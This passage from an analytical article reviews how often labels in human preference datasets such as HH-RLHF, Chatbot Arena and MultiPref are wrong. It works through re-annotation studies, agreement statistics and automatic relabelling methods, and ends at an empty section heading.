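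The 64% covers only pairs whose labels all eight models and most of the lab members disagreed with, so it is not the error rate for the whole dataset. The percentages in that column fit whole numbers of pairs only if there were 33 pairs, 21 of them plain mistakes. The researchers had sampled 40 pairs from the group whose labels all eight models disagreed with, so about half of the sample were plain mistakes. Since that group makes up 7.11% of the dataset, its plain mistakes come to about 3.7% of HH-RLHF, or between 2.6% and 4.8% allowing for sampling error.

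Yeh and colleagues also produced a cleaned version of the dataset, HH-Clean, without more human labels. Their method adjusts the data according to the models' votes, for example by filtering out pairs with low agreement. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, separately on HH-Clean and on the original data, and used GPT-4 to compare the results. The HH-Clean model won or tied 77% of the time, a higher rate than with any of ten other cleaning methods.

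Ties make this figure hard to interpret. Two equally good models that tied on 54% of prompts would also have a win-or-tie rate of 77%. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show how many labels were wrong, because removing pairs in which neither response is clearly better might also help training. GPT-4's ratings may also be biased in the same direction as the reward models' scores, since such models are often trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

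### From 160 pairs to the whole dataset

The lab majority preferred the rejected answer in a quarter of the sample, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of HH-RLHF is mislabeled. Pairs that all eight models opposed make up 25% of the sample and only 7% of the dataset. To correct for this, we multiply each group's error rate (e) by its share of the dataset (W) and add the results:

error rate = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + W₃e₃ + W₄e₄

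The error counts below are illustrative. They add up to 40 of the 160 pairs, to match the published 25%:

| Models that agree with the label | Share of dataset | Wrong labels in sample (illustrative) | Contribution to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5.0 points |
| 1 to 3 | 18.66% | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2.8 points |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 3.7 points |
| All 8 | 37.07% | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1.9 points |

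The result is about 13%, roughly half the rate in the sample.

The real counts can't change the result much. In the first group, the lab majority preferred the rejected answer in at least 21 pairs (the plain mistakes) and at most 33. That leaves between 7 and 19 such pairs for the other three groups. If the share falls from each group to the next, as the researchers report, the rate for the whole dataset is between 9% and 18%.

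The estimate also has sampling error. Each group adds W²e(1 − e)/n to the variance of the estimate, where n is the number of pairs sampled from that group. The standard error is the square root of the sum, which is 2.5 percentage points with the illustrative counts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 8.5% to 18%.

Half of the variance comes from the group in which four to seven models agreed with the label, which contains over 60,000 pairs, of which the lab members saw 40. Errors in the large groups also change the estimate most. Two more wrong labels among the 40 pairs where all eight models agreed with the label would raise the estimate by almost two percentage points, while two more among the pairs where all eight disagreed would raise it by less than half a point. The formula for the interval is also a poor approximation when a sample contains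 only two errors. An exact calculation for 2 errors in 40 gives a range of 0.6% to 17% for that group.

Another weakness of the estimate is that harmless pairs make up half of the sample but about 27% of the dataset. A careful analysis would treat helpful and harmless pairs separately, which would give eight groups of 20 pairs each.

A simple random sample of 160 pairs would have been nearly as precise, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points instead of 4.8. The grouping was more useful for finding mistakes to study, which was the researchers' main goal. They would have needed a random sample of about 1,100 pairs to estimate an error rate of around 13% to within two points.

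### Hidden labels and the choice of answers

The lab members may have known the original labels. Two of their options were "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", and Yeh and colleagues don't describe hiding the labels or shuffling the answers. Knowing the label could bias a judge toward it on a close pair, where it is easy to find reasons for either choice. It could also bias a judge against it, because someone who knows the study is about unreliable labels may look harder for faults in the chosen answer. A study could easily avoid both problems by calling the answers A and B, putting them in random order, and hiding the label and the models' votes until the judging is over.

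The options on the form matter at least as much. The majority preferred the rejected answer in 25% of the 160 pairs and called both answers bad in another 25%. With the same opinions, the lab members would have contradicted the original label on about 38% of pairs if the form had offered only A or B and they had tossed a coin whenever both answers were bad. Leaving out the pairs with two bad answers would instead give a disagreement rate of at least 33%.

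People don't reliably reject a set of bad options, even when they can. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 volunteers a quiz of 30 simple sums, each with two answers to choose from. For three of the sums, both answers were wrong. The volunteers could type in their own answer, but 14 of them didn't spot any of the three. The researchers suspect that the same habit affects preference labels.

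*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building reward models from human-verified preference data, mentions that even trained annotators regularly encountered pairs for which they couldn't confidently pick the better answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, directly tested how much the form of the question matters. They gave 33 students from a graduate computer science course an hour of training and had them judge 720 HH-RLHF pairs, half from the helpful subset and half from the harmless subset. In one task, the students rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two answers, picked A, B or neither, and said how big the difference was. Two students judged each pair, and the same students did both tasks at different times.

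When comparing answers, the two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, for a weighted kappa of 0.40. "Neither" accounted for 20% of all verdicts. From these and the other published figures we can work out the full breakdown:

| Verdicts of the two students | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both picked the same answer | 50% |
| They picked opposite answers | 19% |
| One picked an answer, the other "neither" | 22% |
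| Both said "neither" | 9% |

When both students picked an answer, they agreed 72% of the time. If they had tossed a coin instead of answering "neither", they would have agreed on about 66% of all pairs, which is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. OpenAI's 77% agreement rate for summaries left out comparisons on which a judge was indifferent, so the treatment of undecided judges may explain part of the gap between the two companies.

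The students were also inconsistent with themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared which answer each student favoured when rating the answers separately with which one the same student chose directly. The two matched on 60% of pairs, about as often as two different students matched in the comparison task. On another 28%, the student had a tie in one of the two tasks, and on the remaining 12%, the student favoured opposite answers. In other data, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagreed 60% of the time for both human and AI judges.

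The students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous when two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous cases in the two tasks was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same cases. They conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous however you ask about them. Disagreement in a single re-annotation, with a single form, is therefore weak evidence that a particular pair has no right answer. Some of the low overlap may also come from inconsistent scoring, since only two students scored each pair.

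The study doesn't report how often the students agreed with the crowdworkers, so it gives no error rate for HH-RLHF. But the researchers have released their annotations, and matching them to the original labels would give a comparison more than four times the size of the one by Yeh and colleagues.

### Bad answers that deserved to be chosen

The highest published error figure for HH-RLHF comes from a check of factual accuracy. Góral and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the mathematical questions in the dataset and randomly sampled 50. Three annotators found that the chosen answer was wrong in over 40% of cases, which the researchers treat as a rate of annotation error.

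But the crowdworkers had to pick the better of two answers, and sometimes both were wrong. Góral and colleagues print three of the pairs below as examples of flawed preferences, but only the first label is wrong by the factual standard. In the first pair, the user asks for the square root of 9. The chosen answer is 3.16 and the rejected one is 3. In the second, the user wants to solve 23z + 3 = 10. The correct value is about 0.30, and the crowdworker chose 0.7 over about 2.6, which is further off. In the third, the user asks for 27 + 10, and the assistant doesn't know the answer in either version.

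In a dataset, 40% of the chosen answers could be wrong without a single wrong label. Suppose a model solves 37% of problems, its two attempts at a problem are independent, and the labeler always picks a correct answer if there is one. The chosen answer is then wrong only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 40% of the time. This is plausible for HH-RLHF, because the language models behind it were often bad at arithmetic. To count wrong labels, the annotators would have had to check the rejected answers too.

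The sample is also small. At a rate of 40%, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 50, or about 7 points, so a result slightly above 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 55%. The sample covers only mathematical questions, which are a small and unusual part of a dataset full of recipes, travel tips and attempts to get a model to misbehave.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, used a much larger sample. They read 400 conversations from the harmless data to work out categories, then sorted by hand the chosen answers in a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations in that data, about 4,200. One researcher read each conversation. They judged 11.8% of the answers acceptable because the assistant refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for instance by misunderstanding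 the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is about 1.5 points either way. But these judgments again cover only the chosen answer, and Chehbouni and colleagues say they didn't dispute the crowdworkers' idea of harmlessness. They think the crowdworkers picked the harmful answers because the alternatives were worse. Yeh's group of lab members also found that both answers were often bad, which is the label they gave so many pairs from the harmless data. In one such pair, a user plans to burgle a neighbour and both answers help.

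Labels like these can be correct and still train a model to behave in undesirable ways, a problem that a study looking only for mislabeled pairs would miss. Chehbouni and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on the whole dataset and another on only its helpful part. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the first model's outputs and 0.1% of the second's, often in replies about not understanding the question. The researchers attributed this to the many chosen responses in which the assistant had no answer to give.

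### Audits since then

Later work hasn't settled the error rate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent audit of HH-RLHF, which covers both training and test pairs, but AI models decide which labels are wrong. The largest set of human annotations comes from *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), in which five researchers labeled 6,501 HH-RLHF preferences by the human values expressed in them, such as information seeking or justice. The researchers agreed very well on a trial set of 200 (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85), but they weren't judging whether the crowdworker had picked the better answer.

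As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large re-annotation of HH-RLHF in which experts judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. The 9% to 18% derived above is therefore a rough estimate based on one lab's opinions. It counts only labels that a majority of the lab would reverse and leaves out pairs in which both answers were bad.

A better study wouldn't be very expensive. If three experts each judged the same 1,100 random pairs, they would make 3,300 judgments, fewer than the number of conversations Chehbouni's team read. They could mark toss-ups as "both good" or "both bad" before picking an answer anyway, so the data would give an error rate with and without the toss-ups. Three judgments per pair would also show how often the experts disagree among themselves, a figure that doesn't accompany Anthropic's 63%.

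## Expert checks of votes cast by the public

Researchers have published how often experts agree with the original votes on Chatbot Arena and, on the same pairs of answers, with each other. This information is missing for HH-RLHF, which also collected its choices differently. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

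For *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) didn't write a grading rubric because they thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply it the same way. Visitors to the site vote for the better answer, but the rules don't define "better". Voters get no pay or training and don't have to check any facts. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to judge how reliable a typical voter is. But voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know better than a later reviewer what they wanted.

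### Students check the votes

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 "battles", as the site calls its comparisons. In each one, GPT-4-Turbo, then among OpenAI's strongest models, faced either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at UC Berkeley judged the answers blind. They had instructions to check facts carefully, for instance with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The table shows how often each two judges agreed:

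| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | Experts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers think the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. They estimate that voters disagreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the experts disagreed with each other, and they attribute most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Averaged over the two experts, the gap varies widely, from about 15 points in comparisons against Llama-2-13B to about 1 point in those against GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons, the second expert agreed with voters more often than with the first expert.

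The battles were also one-sided. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82% to 89% of them, so someone who could see the model names and always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have matched either expert more often than the voters did. An agreement rate of 73% to 83% is less impressive on such pairs than it would be on close ones.

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) checked votes from the part of the site where models answer questions about images. They sampled five English battles for each pair of models, which gives a broader mix of easy and close contests. Four PhD students labeled the battles by preference, apparently without instructions to check facts. Three of the students judged the same 100 battles. Excluding ties, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77%.

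### From agreement to voters' errors

The agreement formula used earlier for hired labelers also works here. With two experts and a voter on the same battles, it no longer requires the assumption that any two judges are equally accurate, because the experts' accuracies cancel out:

(2q − 1)² = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1) / (2C₁₂ − 1)

Here q is the voters' accuracy, C₁ and C₂ are their agreement rates with the two experts, and C₁₂ is the experts' agreement rate with each other. For the battles against Llama-2-13B, the right side is 0.456 × 0.556 / 0.796, or about 0.32. That makes 2q − 1 about 0.56 and q about 0.78, so voters were wrong about 22% of the time. Chou and colleagues report only averages, so for VisionArena we still have to assume that the experts are equally accurate.

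Ambiguous pairs would again make the estimate too high, and Chiang and colleagues think they account for most of the experts' disagreements. If experts disagree only on toss-ups, and everybody picks at random on those, the share of wrong votes is simply the experts' agreement with each other minus their agreement with voters. The results are very different from the formula's:

| Battles | Wrong votes if every pair has a right answer | Wrong votes if experts split only on toss-ups |
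|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13% | 1% |
| VisionArena | 20% | 5% |

Each row rests on so few battles that sampling error alone could move these estimates by several points. Chiang and colleagues also don't explain how they handled ties. Still, voters apparently made more mistakes when the opponent was weaker, which is odd because those pairs should be easier to judge. One possible reason is that the students checked facts with a search engine. If Llama-2-13B more often wrote fluent but false answers, both students would catch errors that a hurried voter would miss. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, more of the differences may have been matters of taste.

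Both columns also assume that voters and experts are trying to judge the same thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails badly. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were consistent with one another, as were the experts. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was at most 0.07. On data like these, the formula would wrongly treat a difference in what people were rating as a very high rate of random mistakes. This is less of a problem for Arena, whose voters agree with experts far more often than chance.

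### Two datasets with several judges per pair

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, compares the public with experts only indirectly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. Unlike Arena's voters, these labelers had written criteria and, for some mathematics and reasoning questions, a reference solution. Excluding ties, pairs of labelers agreed 81% of the time on the first turn and 82% on the second.

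Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the MT-Bench answers and 3,000 Arena battles. Again excluding ties, it agreed with the MT-Bench labelers 85% of the time and with Arena's voters 87%. By this measure, the public did as well as the students who labeled MT-Bench, though the questions and models were different and a language model may share some of the public's preferences. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three newer models judge pairs that both experts and crowdworkers had labeled. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points.

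Those pairs come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Each comparison has four human labels, two from paid crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting "tie" as a separate verdict.

When two experts disagree, there is no majority to compare with the crowdworkers' choice. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. The two groups picked opposite answers on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group picked an answer while the other chose a tie. Because these pairs are probably easier to judge, Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite choices ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending only on the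 rule for settling split votes.

Jha made the same comparison between MT-Bench's own researchers and the experts they had recruited. These two groups of experts picked opposite answers in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases, about as often as experts and crowdworkers did, so the 9.2% doesn't necessarily reflect mistakes by crowdworkers.

These disagreements did not change which models ranked highest. Jha got the same ranking of six models from either group's labels in both datasets. Chou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the scores image models got from experts' labels and from users' votes. A ranking averages over many votes, so mistakes that don't consistently favour one model largely cancel out. Agreement between rankings is therefore weak evidence that the individual votes in a preference dataset are right.

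### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI, which supplies expert labelers, reports a much higher rate of disagreement. In an undated blog post written after Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it says it analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It counts every disagreement as the voter's error, under the heading "52% Wrong".

The post describes two of the votes. In one, the user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said Dorothy speaks it when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said she speaks it on arriving in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which actually has nearly twice the area. The losing answer pointed out the difference. Both votes are wrong by the factual standard, but two chosen examples can't show how common such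 votes are.

Surge AI doesn't disclose how it picked the 500 votes or which models they involved. It doesn't say how it counted ties, whether its reviewers could see the original vote, or how often the reviewers agreed with each other. It also has a commercial interest in the result. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), for example, worked with the company to recruit experts at $250 an hour. Chiang and colleagues had an interest too, since they were checking their own website, but they published enough detail for others to question their conclusions.

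LMArena, the company that runs the site, doesn't appear to have answered the post. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies to a different critique and covers issues such as which developers may test unreleased models on the site.

### Why the figures differ

Arena votes in general can't be random, because voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama-2-13B, and coin tosses would have given it about 50%. Yet 52% disagreement between two options would mean that voters did no better than tossing a coin. Either the 500 votes were unusual or the count included something other than opposite choices.

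Ties are the most likely candidate, since agreement is much lower when a study counts them instead of leaving them out:

| Judges | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| VisionArena, user and expert | 72% | 56% |
| VisionArena, two experts | 77% | 59% |
| MT-Bench, two experts, first turn | 81% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, two experts, second turn | 82% | 67% |
| MultiPref, two experts | – | 50% |

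With ties included, users and experts disagreed on 44% of the VisionArena battles, and MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on half of their pairs. Arena's fourth button can add to the disagreement, because one person may vote "tie" where another votes "both are bad". If Surge AI counted all such differences, its 52% would be fairly ordinary. The column without ties is usually more relevant to training data, since researchers often drop ties before training.

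The rate of disagreement also depends on which models are compared. In MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and the human labelers rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Arena shows more battles between models of similar strength because those votes help most in ranking the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that Arena changes the mix of pairings as models are added and removed. The comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B is therefore a poor guide to the typical vote. A sample with more closely matched models would show more disagreement even if the voters were the same.

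Jha's results complicate this explanation. On MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the least closely matched. But the win rates of MultiPref's six models span only about 20 points, which may be too narrow a range for the effect to appear.

Reviewers also differ in what they look for. One who looks up the Dorothy question or calculates the area of a cake pan will overturn votes that a reviewer judging by general impression would leave alone. Reviewers must also decide how much a factual error should count. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports that a key improvement came from telling its experts to focus on major errors and omissions. Under that instruction, a reviewer might forgive the mistake about Dorothy if the rest of the answer were better, but probably not the one about the pans, which could ruin a cake.

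Careless voting could explain some of the disagreement too. Surge AI claims that voters skim for two seconds and that the site has no quality control, but it doesn't report any measurements of reading time. Chiang and colleagues did test a filter for suspicious voters, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 such voters and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal ones. Ordinary carelessness is harder to detect because, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out, a vote by someone who didn't read the answers often looks the same as an honest vote between two answers that are hard to tell apart.

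A site can get around this by testing its voters. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar voting site that ran for four days, partly at a research conference. The site counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and it included some battles where one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these attention checks, but the filters as a whole removed 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes. People at a research conference are probably more careful than the average visitor to Arena, and spotting an off-topic answer is much easier than checking a fact.

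### Stronger models, closer answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 fact-checking study with current models, so there is no direct evidence on whether voters have become better or worse at picking the right answer. Chiang and colleagues' check covered three models, while LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported a site total of more than 3 million votes and 400 models.

Experts seem to agree with each other less when answers are harder to tell apart. In the 2024 check, they agreed 90% of the time when the opponent was Llama-2-13B, but 79% when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas written by AI, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts ties as half votes and the task is unusually subjective. But judging research ideas is closer to what people now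 ask of the best models than the prompts of 2023 were.

Some of the disagreement may arise because voters' own judgments change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. They matched their own earlier choices less often than Arena's voters had matched the fact-checking students. If more Arena battles now end in slight preferences, a single vote will be a less reliable record of the voter's own opinion, and an expert's disagreement with it will be weaker evidence that the vote was a mistake.

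## Automatic relabelling and why its figures conflict

A model can recheck an entire preference dataset, whereas people can recheck a few hundred pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods that do this automatically. Each method flags suspect labels with a language model judge, a reward model or a simpler rule. It then deals with them, for example by deleting the pair or swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

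Published shares of suspect labels vary widely. For HH-RLHF, they range from 7%, the share of labels that all eight outside reward models described earlier disagreed with, to 39%. In a 2026 comparison of five datasets, they range from 1.4% to 48%. Much of this spread comes from the methods and has little to do with how careful the labelers were.

### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF with models that had learned from those same labels. They set aside 10% of about 170,000 pairs for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest, each time in a different random order. Every model then scored both answers in each pair, which gives a margin:

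margin = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

The researchers averaged the ten margins. If the mean is negative, the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, and the label is suspect. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean.

In one pair with a suspect label, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The crowdworker chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study tips, and the mean margin is −5.86. In another pair, a user wants help with a running routine and both answers only ask what kind. The mean margin is 0.0027, so the models score the two answers almost equally on average.

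To check the margins, the researchers sorted the validation pairs from lowest to highest, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them:

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest margins | 95.6% |

A strongly negative margin is therefore a good sign that GPT-4 will disagree with the label. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, whereas the 25% figure counts every pair with a margin below zero. If agreement rises evenly from 16% to 54% across that quarter of the set, GPT-4 would agree with the original label on about 35% of those pairs. It would also disagree with many labels with margins just above zero, which the method treats as correct.

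GPT-4 also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, but they measured this on answers from their own trained models, and it may do worse on HH-RLHF's original pairs.

In a second test, the researchers divided the training pairs into ten equal parts by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts predicted the validation labels less accurately than chance, and swapping the labels in those parts made the data useful for training. They saw this as further evidence that the labels were wrong.

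However, the result follows partly from the sorting. The lowest parts contain the pairs whose labels go against the general pattern in the dataset, and the validation labels mostly follow that pattern. A model trained on those pairs will predict the validation labels badly, whether the pairs are mislabelled or are the only ones labelled correctly.

The 25% also restates the models' accuracy. A negative mean margin means that the ten models together failed to predict the label, so they predicted about 75% of the training labels correctly. That number depends on the models as well as the labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the data for several passes, its accuracy on the training pairs kept rising, while its accuracy on new pairs stalled or fell. Longer training would probably have produced fewer suspect labels, even with the same labels in the dataset.

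Even a perfect reward model would flag some labels as suspect, because under the Bradley-Terry formula labelers sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, especially when the scores are close.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a more general method, which works for any data sorted into categories, such as photographs of cats and dogs. It starts with cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels for the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on that item's label.

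The method then sets a threshold for each category. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the classifier gives to items labeled "dog". If a photograph labeled "cat" gets a probability of "dog" above this threshold, it counts as a likely dog. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong in each category, then flags roughly that many of the least plausible labels.

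*Confident Learning* reports that the method found many label problems in well-known datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors that people recognised and those that confident learning flagged.

Mauck and Mueller (2023) ran HH-RLHF through a commercial product from Cleanlab, a company that maintains software based on confident learning. In one pair the product flagged, the user asks how to make a piñata. The chosen answer only describes what a piñata is, while the rejected one explains how to make it. Their post on the company's blog, *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, reports many more labels like this but gives no count, and it advertises the product.

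Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, do give counts. They used Cleanlab's open-source library on five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
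| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Both | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

They call these shares estimated noise ratios. Taken at face value, the ratios mean that nearly half of the labels in SHP are wrong, while almost none are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

### Single answers and comparisons

The items in this table are probably not preference pairs. Pan and colleagues define an item as a prompt with one answer, and they use the same definition in *CleanRM*. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF all contain ratings of single answers. According to the appendix, the researchers turned these ratings into two categories by checking whether each was above the dataset's median.

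The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers prepared HH-RLHF and SHP. For HH-RLHF, the count of 321,600 items is about twice the dataset's roughly 161,000 training pairs, which strongly suggests that they split each pair into a "good" item (the chosen answer) and a "bad" item (the rejected one). SHP's count of 355,456 doesn't settle whether they split its pairs too, since it is less than the 385,000 pairs in the full dataset.

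Splitting pairs in this way makes correct labels look wrong. "Chosen" only means better than the other answer, but the classifier processes each answer separately. The rejected answer is labelled "bad" even if both are good, and the chosen one is labelled "good" even if both are terrible. In the HH-RLHF pair where both answers help a user plan a burglary, for example, one would be labelled "good".

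We can calculate the size of this effect when every label is correct. Suppose a perfect judge looks at one answer at a time and calls it good if its quality is above the dataset's median. If the quality of the two answers in a pair is unrelated, both are above the median in a quarter of the pairs and both are below it in another quarter. The judge contradicts one of the two labels in each of these pairs, which make up half of the dataset, so it contradicts 25% of all labels.

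More generally, if a share s of the pairs have both answers on the same side of the median, the judge contradicts s/2 of the items. Two answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, especially if they come from similar models. If s were 78%, the judge would contradict 39% of the items, which is the share flagged in HH-RLHF.

Because of its thresholds, confident learning doesn't flag every label that contradicts the classifier. Even with an ideal classifier, it would estimate that about 17% of the labels are wrong when the quality of the two answers is unrelated. The share rises as the two answers become more alike. If the classifier can't tell chosen answers from rejected ones at all, its probabilities scatter around 50%, the thresholds also settle near 50%, and the method flags about half of the items. The 47.77% for SHP is close to that, so it may mainly show that the classifier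 had learned very little.

The three low figures have other explanations than careful labelling:

- **HelpSteer:** A rating describes the answer itself, so a classifier that sees one answer has a fair chance of predicting it. The two categories also appear to be very unequal. A model's reported squared error of 0.083 and R² of 0.087 imply a variance of 0.083 / (1 − 0.087), or 0.091. For labels of 0 and 1, this means that about 90% are the same, and always guessing the common label would be wrong only 10% of the time.
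- **UltraFeedback:** The labels come from GPT-4's overall scores, which Argilla's researchers had found inconsistent enough to replace. Confident learning still flagged only 6% of them.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** The labels show how severe the harm in an answer is, and not which of two answers a person preferred. In the related BeaverTails data, crowdworkers agreed far more often about safety than about preferences.

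Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low figures as a reason to treat these three datasets as reliable ground truth in their experiments.

### Letting people guide the models

Other researchers have people label a small part of the data and use those labels to correct the rest. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model trained on these labels scores the pairs, and the method sorts them by margin. It accepts the labels with high margins and swaps those with the most negative margins. People label some of the doubtful pairs in between, starting with the lowest margins. A new reward model is then trained on the accepted labels and several copies of each human label, and the process repeats.

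On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% when humans labelled only 6% of the pairs. On the TL;DR data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labelled 7%. These figures seem to show that a small amount of human labelling can replace a much larger amount.

However, the experiments involved no new human labelling. Xu and colleagues were worried about errors in the original labels, so they trained a reward model on them and swapped the label wherever the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The revised labels served both as the correct answers and as the "human" labels that the method required. The 89.6% accuracy therefore measures agreement with labels partly set by a reward model.

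To justify the swaps, they trained language models on both versions of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's responses with those of the model they had started from. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the revised ones. On TL;DR, it was 59.4% and 60.2%. With about 4,000 test prompts, the TL;DR difference could be due to chance. The HH-RLHF result suggests that the swaps helped overall, at least by Claude's judgment, but some of the labels they swapped may have been correct.

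Skywork AI's researchers collected new human judgments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

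In the last stage, reward models trained on this data filtered tens of millions of public pairs. The final collection contains 26 million of the 40 million pairs. The researchers note that not all of the discarded pairs are incorrect, so the 35% discarded isn't an error rate.

They also labeled the human-verified pairs again in four ways. The table shows how often the new labels matched the verified ones:

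| Second labelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

Someone auditing this set with the language models alone would report 25% of the objective labels and 37% of the subjective ones as suspect, although people had carefully checked all of them. People working without language models also disagreed with about a fifth of the verified labels. The 93% may be somewhat inflated, since the examples come from the same verified collection and so pass on its annotators' habits.

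### From flagged labels to an error rate

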